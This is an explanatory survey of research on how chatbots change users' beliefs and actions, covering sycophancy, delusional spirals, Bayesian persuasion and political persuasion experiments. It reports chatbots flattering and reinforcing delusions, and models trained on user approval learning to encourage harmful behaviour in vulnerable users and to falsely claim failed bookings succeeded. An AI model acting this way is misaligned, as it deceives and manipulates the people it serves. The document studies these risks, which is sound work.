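# How large language models change people's beliefs, feelings and actions

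## Persuasion, manipulation and action through other people

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people converse with such a model. People use them to draft letters, look things up, and talk over their jobs, health and relationships. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million. What a chatbot writes can change what these people believe, how they feel and what they do. A chatbot can affect the world without hands, a bank account or email access of its own, because a person who follows its suggestion supplies them.

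During a very long conversation with ChatGPT, an Ontario man named Brooks came to believe he had uncovered a serious cybersecurity threat. He says he asked the chatbot for some sort of reality check. Transcripts that CTV News obtained contain replies such as "you are not crazy, you are ahead" and "you should not walk away from this". Brooks warned Canada's federal police and other agencies of a nonexistent disaster, and he stopped believing in it after a competing chatbot told him the claims were false. He has since sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the claim that the chatbot talked him into alerting the authorities is partly an allegation in a lawsuit.

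Brooks's beliefs, feelings and actions all changed. He became convinced of a threat, he describes extreme anxiety, paranoia and trouble sleeping and eating, and he contacted the agencies. These effects often occur together, but not always. Another ChatGPT user, a woman named Small, went to a beach expecting to meet the soulmate the chatbot had promised her. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that she ended up sobbing in her car, yet still believed in the days that followed, while the chatbot assured her that the soulmate was on the way. People can also act without being persuaded, for example by sending a message that a chatbot drafted without being convinced that it is a good one. An experiment that asks only about opinions will therefore miss many effects on feelings and actions.

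### Where a chatbot's answers come from

A model generated the replies that Brooks received; nobody at OpenAI wrote them. The developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text until it is good at predicting what comes next. The model can pick up manipulative language at this stage because, as *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out, the text includes novels and other writing with examples of it.

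Post-training then shapes how the model behaves in conversation. In the classic version, people judge the model's answers, and developers use those judgements to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers a person would approve of. They then adjust the original model, using the preference model's score as a reward. Developers have since added other material, including artificial examples based on written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central.

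Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model that learns from approval will learn to agree. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues tested 11 models for sycophancy, using general requests for advice and 2,000 prompts based on Reddit posts in which other Reddit users thought the poster was in the wrong. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model answered that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

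A company or an experimenter can also steer a model without retraining it by using a system prompt, which gives the model instructions before the conversation begins and which the user usually never sees. Even small instructions can matter. Cheng's team found that telling a model to start its output with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

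Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour by communication. It includes a doctor explaining why a patient should stop smoking as well as a swindler deceiving a victim. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can examine, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, but concede that it is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

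Deception is a form of manipulation that systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A chatbot that accidentally gives the wrong train time has therefore not deceived anyone. Much manipulation involves no falsehood, as when someone exploits a friend's loneliness while saying only true things. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it works through threats or incentives that a person cannot reasonably resist. El-Sayed and colleagues judged that the AI systems of 2024 could not physically coerce people.

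A manipulative cue is a recognisable manipulative move in a message, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Brooks's transcripts appear to contain one, the assurance that "the implications are real and urgent".

### Manipulation without a clear intention

Philosophers developed their theories of manipulation for human beings, who want things from one another. It is unclear whether a chatbot wants anything, and the reply about the feigned unemployment is a fair test of the theories. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the main ones.

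One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising or hypnosis to do, but this is too narrow. It excludes the chatbot's reply, which gives the user a reason (you wanted to understand the relationship) to think over. It also excludes guilt trips and nagging between people, since the target can still think. Extending the definition to every non-rational influence would cover far too much, including dressing up for a job interview.

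Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The reply fits this definition rather better. Cheng's team had more than 2,400 people chat with sycophantic and non-sycophantic models. Participants rated both kinds as objective equally often, although discussing a conflict with the sycophantic kind left them more convinced that they were right and less inclined to apologise. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, thinks users know that models flatter them but don't know what the flattery does. The definition's weakness is that it excludes open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging for a phone. The fuller wording that El-Sayed and colleagues quote also requires the influence to be intentional, which brings back the original difficulty.

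A third approach treats manipulation as trickery that leaves the target in a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or attention fixed on the wrong thing. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. Whether it covers chatbots depends on who decides what is faulty. In some versions, the manipulator must regard the induced state as faulty, and it is doubtful that a chatbot regards anything that way. In other versions, the state only has to be faulty in fact, and a user who comes away thinking that two years of lying was a form of curiosity probably qualifies. But if intention isn't required at all, honest errors also count as manipulation, because giving someone the wrong train time also leaves them with a false belief.

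*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines manipulation without requiring intent. The system's objective must give it an incentive to produce the effect, which rules out mere error. Sycophancy would meet this condition if training rewarded approval. The paper acknowledges that the definition is still broad enough to include jokes and plot twists.

Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever method works without caring whether it shows the target good reasons. This fits chatbots well, because a preference model that scores approval does not measure whether the user approved for a good reason. One might object that a program cares about nothing, so even its correct sums would be manipulative. Klenk could reply that what matters is how the system operates, and that a developer who tests whether a model's answers give people sound reasons has built some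 of the missing care into it. On a related view, the designers are the careless ones, because they took too little trouble to prevent manipulative behaviour.

Philosophers have not generally agreed on any of these accounts, and some doubt that any definition can cover all the cases. But there is less reason to require a conscious plan, since people who manipulate others do not always have one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Those who want to keep intention in the definition can say that chatbots manipulate only in a looser sense. By contrast, Christian Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards than people ordinarily face.

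### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Influencing someone can cause process harm, which is the wrong of working around their judgement, and outcome harm, which is the damage that follows if their belief or behaviour changes for the worse. For example, a friend might manipulate a woman into staying away from an abusive partner whom she has decided to leave but feels drawn back to. Most people would say that the friend did right on balance, but that an honest method would have been better if one was available. The manipulation still caused process harm because it worked around her judgement. A failed attempt at manipulation causes only process harm. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm alone, as when someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal and neither party knows that the child is allergic to it.

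Researchers need separate measures for process harm and outcome harm. Propensity, a proxy for process harm, is how often a model uses manipulative cues, which researchers can count in transcripts. Efficacy, a proxy for outcome harm, is how far a model's messages change people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a control group. Efficacy is a rough proxy because it does not distinguish people persuaded by a good argument from people persuaded by a trick. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so one measure cannot replace the other. The law may focus mainly on outcomes, as the European Union's AI Act does in banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

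### People who carry a model's influence

A human intermediary is a person who willingly carries out a model's suggestion and so passes on its effects to the world or other people. In the simplest case, the person follows the suggestion in their own life. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. About three quarters of them later reported following its advice.

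A model can also affect other people when a user passes on its words. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users repeatedly asked Claude "what should I say" and received complete romantic messages, with emojis and instructions to "wait 3-4 hours" before sending. The users appeared to send them largely unchanged. Some people who had sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it ("it wasn't me"). The recipient may not know that a model wrote the message.

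Brooks believed he was serving a cause when he tried to warn the authorities. A chatbot can also mobilise users, which means getting them to act for a cause they already support, without changing their minds. A man named James acted for the model itself. Convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, he spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI and kept the plan secret in case the company shut the chatbot down (Michigan Public, 2026). Evidence that the threat was not real was enough to end Brooks's campaign, but James would presumably have had to change his mind about what the chatbot was before he gave up his plan.

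A model can also get people to act by paying them, even if they hold none of these beliefs. Someone paid to deliver a parcel or make a phone call on a model's instructions does not have to share the model's aim, or even know it. A test of persuasion would not detect this influence, because nobody's opinion has changed.

A person can act willingly and still have been manipulated, because manipulation ordinarily works through the target's own choice. If it left no choice, it would be closer to force. The philosopher Sarah Buss takes this as a reason to doubt that manipulation undermines autonomy at all. Massimo Renzo draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that manipulators turn a person's capacity to act on reasons against that person.

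*The Code That Binds Us*, by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, applies a more practical test from medical ethics to AI assistants. Consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, gives it voluntarily and knows enough of the relevant facts. Nobody forced James to buy the computer, but on almost any view of what ChatGPT is, he was badly informed about what he was rescuing. Voluntariness can also be in doubt. The paper argues that emotional dependence on an assistant makes it harder to decide freely and can expose a user to manipulation even if neither the assistant nor its developer intended any.

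Adults sometimes knowingly leave a decision to someone else, and Sharma and colleagues count that as a problem only where it leads to distorted beliefs, judgements that are not the person's own, or actions at odds with their values. Sometimes the person harmed is someone other than the willing user. Some of the romantic scripts in the study's data included psychological manipulation tactics. The sender had asked for the script, and the target may never have used the chatbot.

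### How to read an effect size

In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. Some people would say this after almost any conversation, so the study randomly assigned other participants to a control group that talked to the chatbot about hobbies and interests. In that group, 59.5% reported following its advice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so the difference of 16.1 percentage points estimates how much discussing a personal problem, rather than hobbies and interests, raised the share who reported following the chatbot's advice.

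| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points (pp) | 75.6 − 59.5 | 16.1 pp |
| Relative increase | 75.6 ÷ 59.5 = 1.27 | 27% |
| Odds ratio | (75.6 ÷ 24.4) ÷ (59.5 ÷ 40.5) | about 2.1 |

The odds of an event are the share of people for whom it happened divided by the share for whom it did not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The share of people who followed the advice rose by only about a quarter, although the odds ratio was 2.1. When an event is rare, even a doubling can be a small change. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the share and roughly doubles the odds, but it is only one percentage point. A relative figure is therefore hard to interpret without the control group's figure.

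Many persuasion experiments ask participants for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. If the average rating ends at 58 among people who talked to a model and at 52 in the control group, the effect is 6 percentage points. That could mean that everybody moved a little, or that one person in ten moved by 60 points and the rest did not move. The estimates are also uncertain. Luettgau and colleagues report a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 22 points around their estimate of 16, and that interval does not account for the possibility that participants misreported what they had done.

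## Theory and simulated users

Researchers can study persuasion without recruiting participants. They can calculate how an ideal reasoner would respond to a message, or have one language model play the user while another plays the chatbot. Both methods can show whether a suspected mechanism could work, but not how much real people's views would change. Researchers can also push a simulated user towards a delusion or a drug habit, which would be unethical with a real person.

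### The honest prosecutor

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge is an ideal Bayesian. She starts with a 0.3 probability that the defendant is guilty (her prior) and revises it by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. She regards convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equally bad, so she convicts if her probability of guilt reaches 0.5.

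The prosecutor may not lie or hide anything. He chooses the investigation, for example which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, and must then report the result in full. The judge knows what he chose and why. If he investigates nothing, she acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below her threshold. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also points to guilt for three in seven innocent defendants. For 100 defendants, the results are:

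| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the result points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives the judge a new probability of

(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The prosecutor cannot get a 61st conviction, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and there are only 30 guilty people to go round.

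Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to her prior, and here they do: (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0) = 0.3. The prosecutor can choose how her beliefs spread out around that average, and he arranges for as many as possible to land exactly on the threshold. This makes her certain of innocence in the other 40 cases, but that doesn't hurt him because she would have acquitted those defendants anyway. An experiment that recorded only her average belief would find no effect, even though the conviction rate rose from 0 to 60%. The judge gains nothing by listening, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

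Carefully selected true statements can therefore steer even a listener who reasons perfectly and knows that someone is trying to steer her. The prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows the result, whereas a chatbot can have the facts available and mention only some of them. This gives the chatbot more freedom than the prosecutor if the user doesn't realise what it is doing. If the user does realise, the chatbot may have less freedom, because a judge who knew that the prosecutor could hide unfavourable results would trust the favourable ones less.

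### A chatbot that agrees with the user

The prosecutor wants a particular verdict. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a chatbot that has no such aim and only agrees with whatever the user has just said. The user is trying to find out whether something is true, for example whether vaccines are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

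1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she speaks in their favour 70% of the time and against them 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of news. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random and reports accurately. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
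4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The model's main setting is the share of replies that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading chatbots but treat it only as a rough guide.

In the basic version, the user starts undecided and believes that the chatbot is impartial. Each report therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) in one direction or the other. Suppose vaccines are safe but she begins by voicing a doubt. A sycophantic reply makes her 60% sure that they are dangerous. She is then more likely to voice the doubt again, and if she does, another sycophantic reply makes her 69% sure. Once reports of danger outnumber reports of safety by 12, she is more than 99% sure of a falsehood, which the paper calls a catastrophic delusional spiral.

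The team simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but significantly more common even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users ended up deluded, and the other half became equally sure of the truth without having better grounds for their certainty. A chatbot that invented reports at random, ignoring the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer at every level, so false statements alone do not explain the effect of sycophancy.

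Preventing the chatbot from saying false things is only a partial remedy. When Chandra and colleagues limited it to choosing between true reports, spirals became less common but still increased with sycophancy. In their model, a user who voices the false opinion would hear a misleading report, meaning a true one that points to the falsehood, from an impartial chatbot 40% of the time. A fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot gives her one if either of its two pieces of news is misleading, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). While she is undecided, this does no harm on average, because the chatbot favors the truth just as strongly when she voices the true opinion. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the falsehood, she can expect more reports that point to the falsehood than to the truth, even though every report is true.

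The other remedy is to warn the user. She knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, and she uses its replies to infer both how sycophantic it is and the truth about vaccines. The warning also reduced spirals but did not end them. If most replies are sycophantic, she notices and stops learning from the chatbot, which leaves her undecided but not deluded. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, the rate of spirals stayed significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot, presumably because the chatbot was informative often enough to be believed. Combining the remedies did not solve the problem. For a warned user, the truthful chatbot was more dangerous than the one that made things up. The authors suspect that this is because selected facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy for her to detect.

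The title's phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" needs qualifying, however. Someone whose beliefs are well calibrated is wrong only about once in every hundred times that she is 99% sure. So a user who starts undecided, and whose uncertainty about the chatbot is realistic, can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the chatbots she thinks she might be facing. This limit doesn't apply to the unwarned user, because she is mistaken about her source. Most of the large effect in the simulations therefore comes from misplaced trust, which is a less surprising cause of error. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter, citing the point by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

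A more serious difficulty is that the simulated user starts out undecided. Few people are undecided about whether they are trapped in a false universe, which is one of the real delusions the paper mentions. Someone who gives such an idea a 1% chance would need a surplus of 23 misleading reports to become 99% sure of it. At first, she would also voice the sensible opinion 99% of the time, and the sycophantic chatbot would agree with it. The paper notes that a better-informed starting belief makes spirals rarer without changing the pattern. So the model doesn't explain how someone comes to suspect something outlandish, though it can explain how a suspicion grows once she takes it seriously.

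Some people can probably also resist better than an ideal reasoner, which the paper argues marks the upper limit of human resistance. A stubborn person who ignores new evidence reasons badly but cannot spiral in this way. People can also get bored or check with another source, as Brooks did with a competing chatbot, while the simulated user has nobody else to ask. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) objects instead that earlier models explain the shift into delusion with heuristic arguments and case studies. It models the user's opinion mathematically as having two stable states, one of them delusional, and studies how the user switches between them.

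### Feedback between the user's biases and the chatbot's

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, start from the biases that real people have, whereas Chandra's user has none. The title borrows a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. People give extra weight to information that fits what they already believe, reason their way towards comforting conclusions, and readily attribute feelings and intentions to machines. Training has made chatbots sycophantic, with a fluent, confident tone whether or not the content is right. A chatbot also receives the whole conversation so far as input each time it replies, so any suspicions the user voices influence its later answers, which the user may take as independent confirmation.

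This account gives more reason than Chandra's to expect the risk to differ between people. Dohnány and colleagues think the mechanism applies to everyone to some degree, but people with mental health conditions face the greatest risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people may talk to a chatbot more and have fewer friends with whom to check its answers.

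To test the idea, the team had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play both user and chatbot in 300 ten-turn conversations. Each began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The simulated users varied in paranoia, and the chatbots had one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A one-point rise in the chatbot's rating predicted a 0.37-point rise in the user's next message, and a one-point rise in the user's rating predicted a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's.

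This is weak evidence about people because one model wrote both sides of the conversation and graded the result, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to encourage paranoia. They acknowledge that studying simulated users can reveal little about human thinking, that much of their proposal is speculative, and that nobody knows how common the feedback is.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found that two-way influence between user and chatbot fitted the chat logs of 19 users better than one-way influence. A good fit does not prove cause, so sceptics can still say that the user would have become deluded anyway and the chatbot only supplied the theme, as radio and television did for earlier generations.

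### Training on simulated approval

Both accounts assume that the chatbot is sycophantic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined how sycophancy might arise, and how much worse it might get, if developers trained chatbots directly on users' approval. Developers had become interested in this because thumbs-up clicks cost them nothing and reflect what customers like.

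The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It talked to users played by other language models, which then rated its replies. The team trained it towards the conversations with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, and then repeated the process with the new version. They used four settings:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
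|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking system had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

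The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the model was at first almost entirely well behaved in most settings. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one over three times as large as the original model.

Real people in therapy often value hard truths, so the team made most of the simulated users in the therapy setting sensible. Only a small minority rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval, and the model could tell them apart from the descriptions, so it learned to do this without being told to look for vulnerable people. The result held even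 when the difference between the descriptions had nothing to do with gullibility.

Williams and colleagues had trouble undoing this. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little good, even when they made up three quarters of it. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better but could backfire. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to question whether the user really wanted to go. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did not make the therapist much safer.

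When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, the therapy model nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these justifications don't show whether it intended to manipulate anyone.

The experiment used only simulated users, and its designers decided in advance that some of them would reward harm. They concede that the setting with the risky choice was unrealistic. The study shows that if such users exist and a model can recognise them, the model can learn to find them through ordinary training on approval. It doesn't show how many such users there are.

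OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related problem with real users. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The episode supports Williams and colleagues' conclusions that training on approval can make a model more sycophantic and that the usual tests can miss this. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is uncertain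 how much the ratings contributed, and the company did not report that the model had targeted particular users.

Whether a model singles people out seems to depend on the information available to it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be empathetic, using the emotional reactions of simulated users as the reward. Some of these users had a hidden goal of being told they had done nothing wrong. The team varied the share of these users from none to half, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In 500 of the posts, other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault.

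Before training, the model told about 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training hardly changed this rate when no training users wanted validation, but the rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share who did. The model could still distinguish at-fault posters from blameless ones, but its threshold for telling posters they were not in the wrong had dropped, so it also said this more often to those who were blameless. Asking for honesty helped little. The rate rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

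However, when the training users stated what they wanted, the model targeted some of them, much as in the 2024 experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of the posters who sought validation, at fault or not, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. So a model trained for approval may mislead a vulnerable few if it can identify them, and everybody if it cannot. Most people do not say that they want flattery, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations might well be able to guess.

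Zhang and colleagues also examined empathetic models that other teams had released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more than the models they were built from did. But the empathetic models differed from those earlier models in several ways, and a prediction made in advance about two of the empathetic models held for only one. The controlled experiments used small models and a single family of simulated users. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy again showed little or no change.

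### Automatic tests of persuasion and manipulation

Tests that miss such changes may be measuring something else, such as a model's willingness to persuade. The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE; Kowal et al., 2025) records whether a model tries to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) reports that models differ widely in how willing they are to persuade, and often attempt persuasion on harmful topics that they would refuse to help with directly. DarkBench (Kran et al., 2025) looks for dark patterns, which are design tricks that serve a company at the user's expense, such as a chatbot steering people towards its developer's products.

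Other tests follow a conversation over many turns. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, in which a simulated user talks to a chatbot for 20 turns, starting from one of 30 prompts on subjects such as conspiracy theories and AI consciousness. GPT-5 then grades each reply on nine criteria, including whether the chatbot pushed back and whether it reinforced a delusion. Like APE and DarkBench, SpiralBench tests propensity.

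Automatic tests of persuasiveness usually have the model try to persuade another language model. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on the same 15 models. In one test, the model plays a con artist who tries to get a donation from a target who has an imaginary $100. In others, it argues for eating less meat, promotes a false answer to a factual question, or rewrites a text to make it more convincing. If the tests all measured the same ability, they should rank the models in roughly the same order.

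The nine tests did not rank the models in the same order. The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated, the average correlation was 0.25, and correcting for random error raised it only to 0.29. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Most tests put the smallest models near the bottom, but the average correlation was zero among the five most advanced models, which are the ones regulators worry about most.

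Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A model that declines to play the con artist raises no money and scores zero, like a model that tries and fails. Excluding refusals raised the average correlation to 0.34. Some refusals are harder to spot. When told to argue for a false answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected it in 64% of its attempts. When it did argue for the false answer, the simulated reader accepted it 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Its overall score therefore understated its ability to mislead. A developer can measure that ability by testing a model before its final safety training, but outside researchers usually have only the released version.

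The tests of ordinary argument agreed moderately well with one another (0.56), but this may reflect general ability rather than persuasion. Most of them also tracked scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following, and one correlated with general ability at 0.90, more closely than with any other persuasion test. The three tests of manipulation hardly agreed with one another (0.03). With so few tests, this contrast is only suggestive, but Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study of six models in six settings that found almost no link between how often a model manipulated in one setting and in another. That study concluded that models have no stable tendency to manipulate.

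Persuasion may vary with the task, which would explain the low agreement between the automatic tests. A good barrister might be bad at fraud, for example. Each test could then be a fair measure of its own task, but no single score would measure persuasiveness in general, and a developer who reports a low score on one manipulation test would not have shown that the model is safe on the others. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that makers of the most capable models commit to assessing, so the choice of test could affect whether a model looks safe enough to release.

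A deeper problem is that the simulated users have nothing at stake. The con artist's target does not need the $100 for rent, and a simulated user who takes up smoking will not fall ill. Simulated users also don't take a day to think about a decision or ask a relative for advice. Post-training may have taught a simulated listener to be agreeable, so it may give in for that reason and not because the argument was good. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a different model as the listener and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83, but both models could still differ from people.

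Automatic judges have had some success in matching human judgements. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two people labelled 150 replies, and where they agreed, the automatic judges matched them at least 96% of the time. The task was to recognise whether a reply told the poster they were not in the wrong, which can be read directly from the text. Judging which of two arguments is more persuasive is harder, and the judge that Dementaviciute and colleagues used agreed with human verdicts 77% of the time. Their earlier review of the field found that automatic scores matched human data well for methods that rate arguments, but that results were mixed for methods that claim to measure a change in belief or behaviour.

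## Experiments on political opinions

Simulated users have no opinions of their own to change, so measuring how well a model persuades requires experiments with people. Many of these experiments are about politics. Participants rate their agreement with a political position, some of them talk to a model instructed to argue for it, and then everyone rates their agreement again.

### The largest study

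*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, which tested 19 models on 707 political positions balanced between left and right. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and talked to a model for 2 to 10 turns. They could stop after the second turn without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

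In the average condition, the models moved opinions 9.4 percentage points towards the position they argued for. Among people who disagreed at first, and so had more room to move, the effect was 15.2 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 more. But nine minutes of conversation contain far more material than 200 words, so the advantage may not come from the back-and-forth. In a much smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

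### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied several features of the models separately:

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 pp |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 pp, not significant |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | +2.3 pp |
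| The same, for commercial models | +0.6 pp |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 pp |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 pp |

Larger models were more persuasive on the whole. The trend was clear among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, whose developers each did their own post-training. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet they differed more in persuasiveness than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. An ordinary update can therefore make a popular chatbot noticeably more persuasive, perhaps without the developer intending it.

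The team also tried to make models more persuasive. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. They had more success training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the predictor chose one. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards at the big companies would not stop somebody from building a persuasive chatbot at home.

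The team compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with seven strategies, most of them from research on human persuasion. The plain instruction produced an effect of 8.3 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that both may still work for human persuaders, for example if people think an AI has less empathy.

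The most persuasive combinations of all these features moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at first.

### Elections in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than a choice between candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments in which models argued for one of the two main contenders in a national election. The elections were the US presidential race of 2024 and two held in 2025, Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential one. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model instructed to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments to each person.

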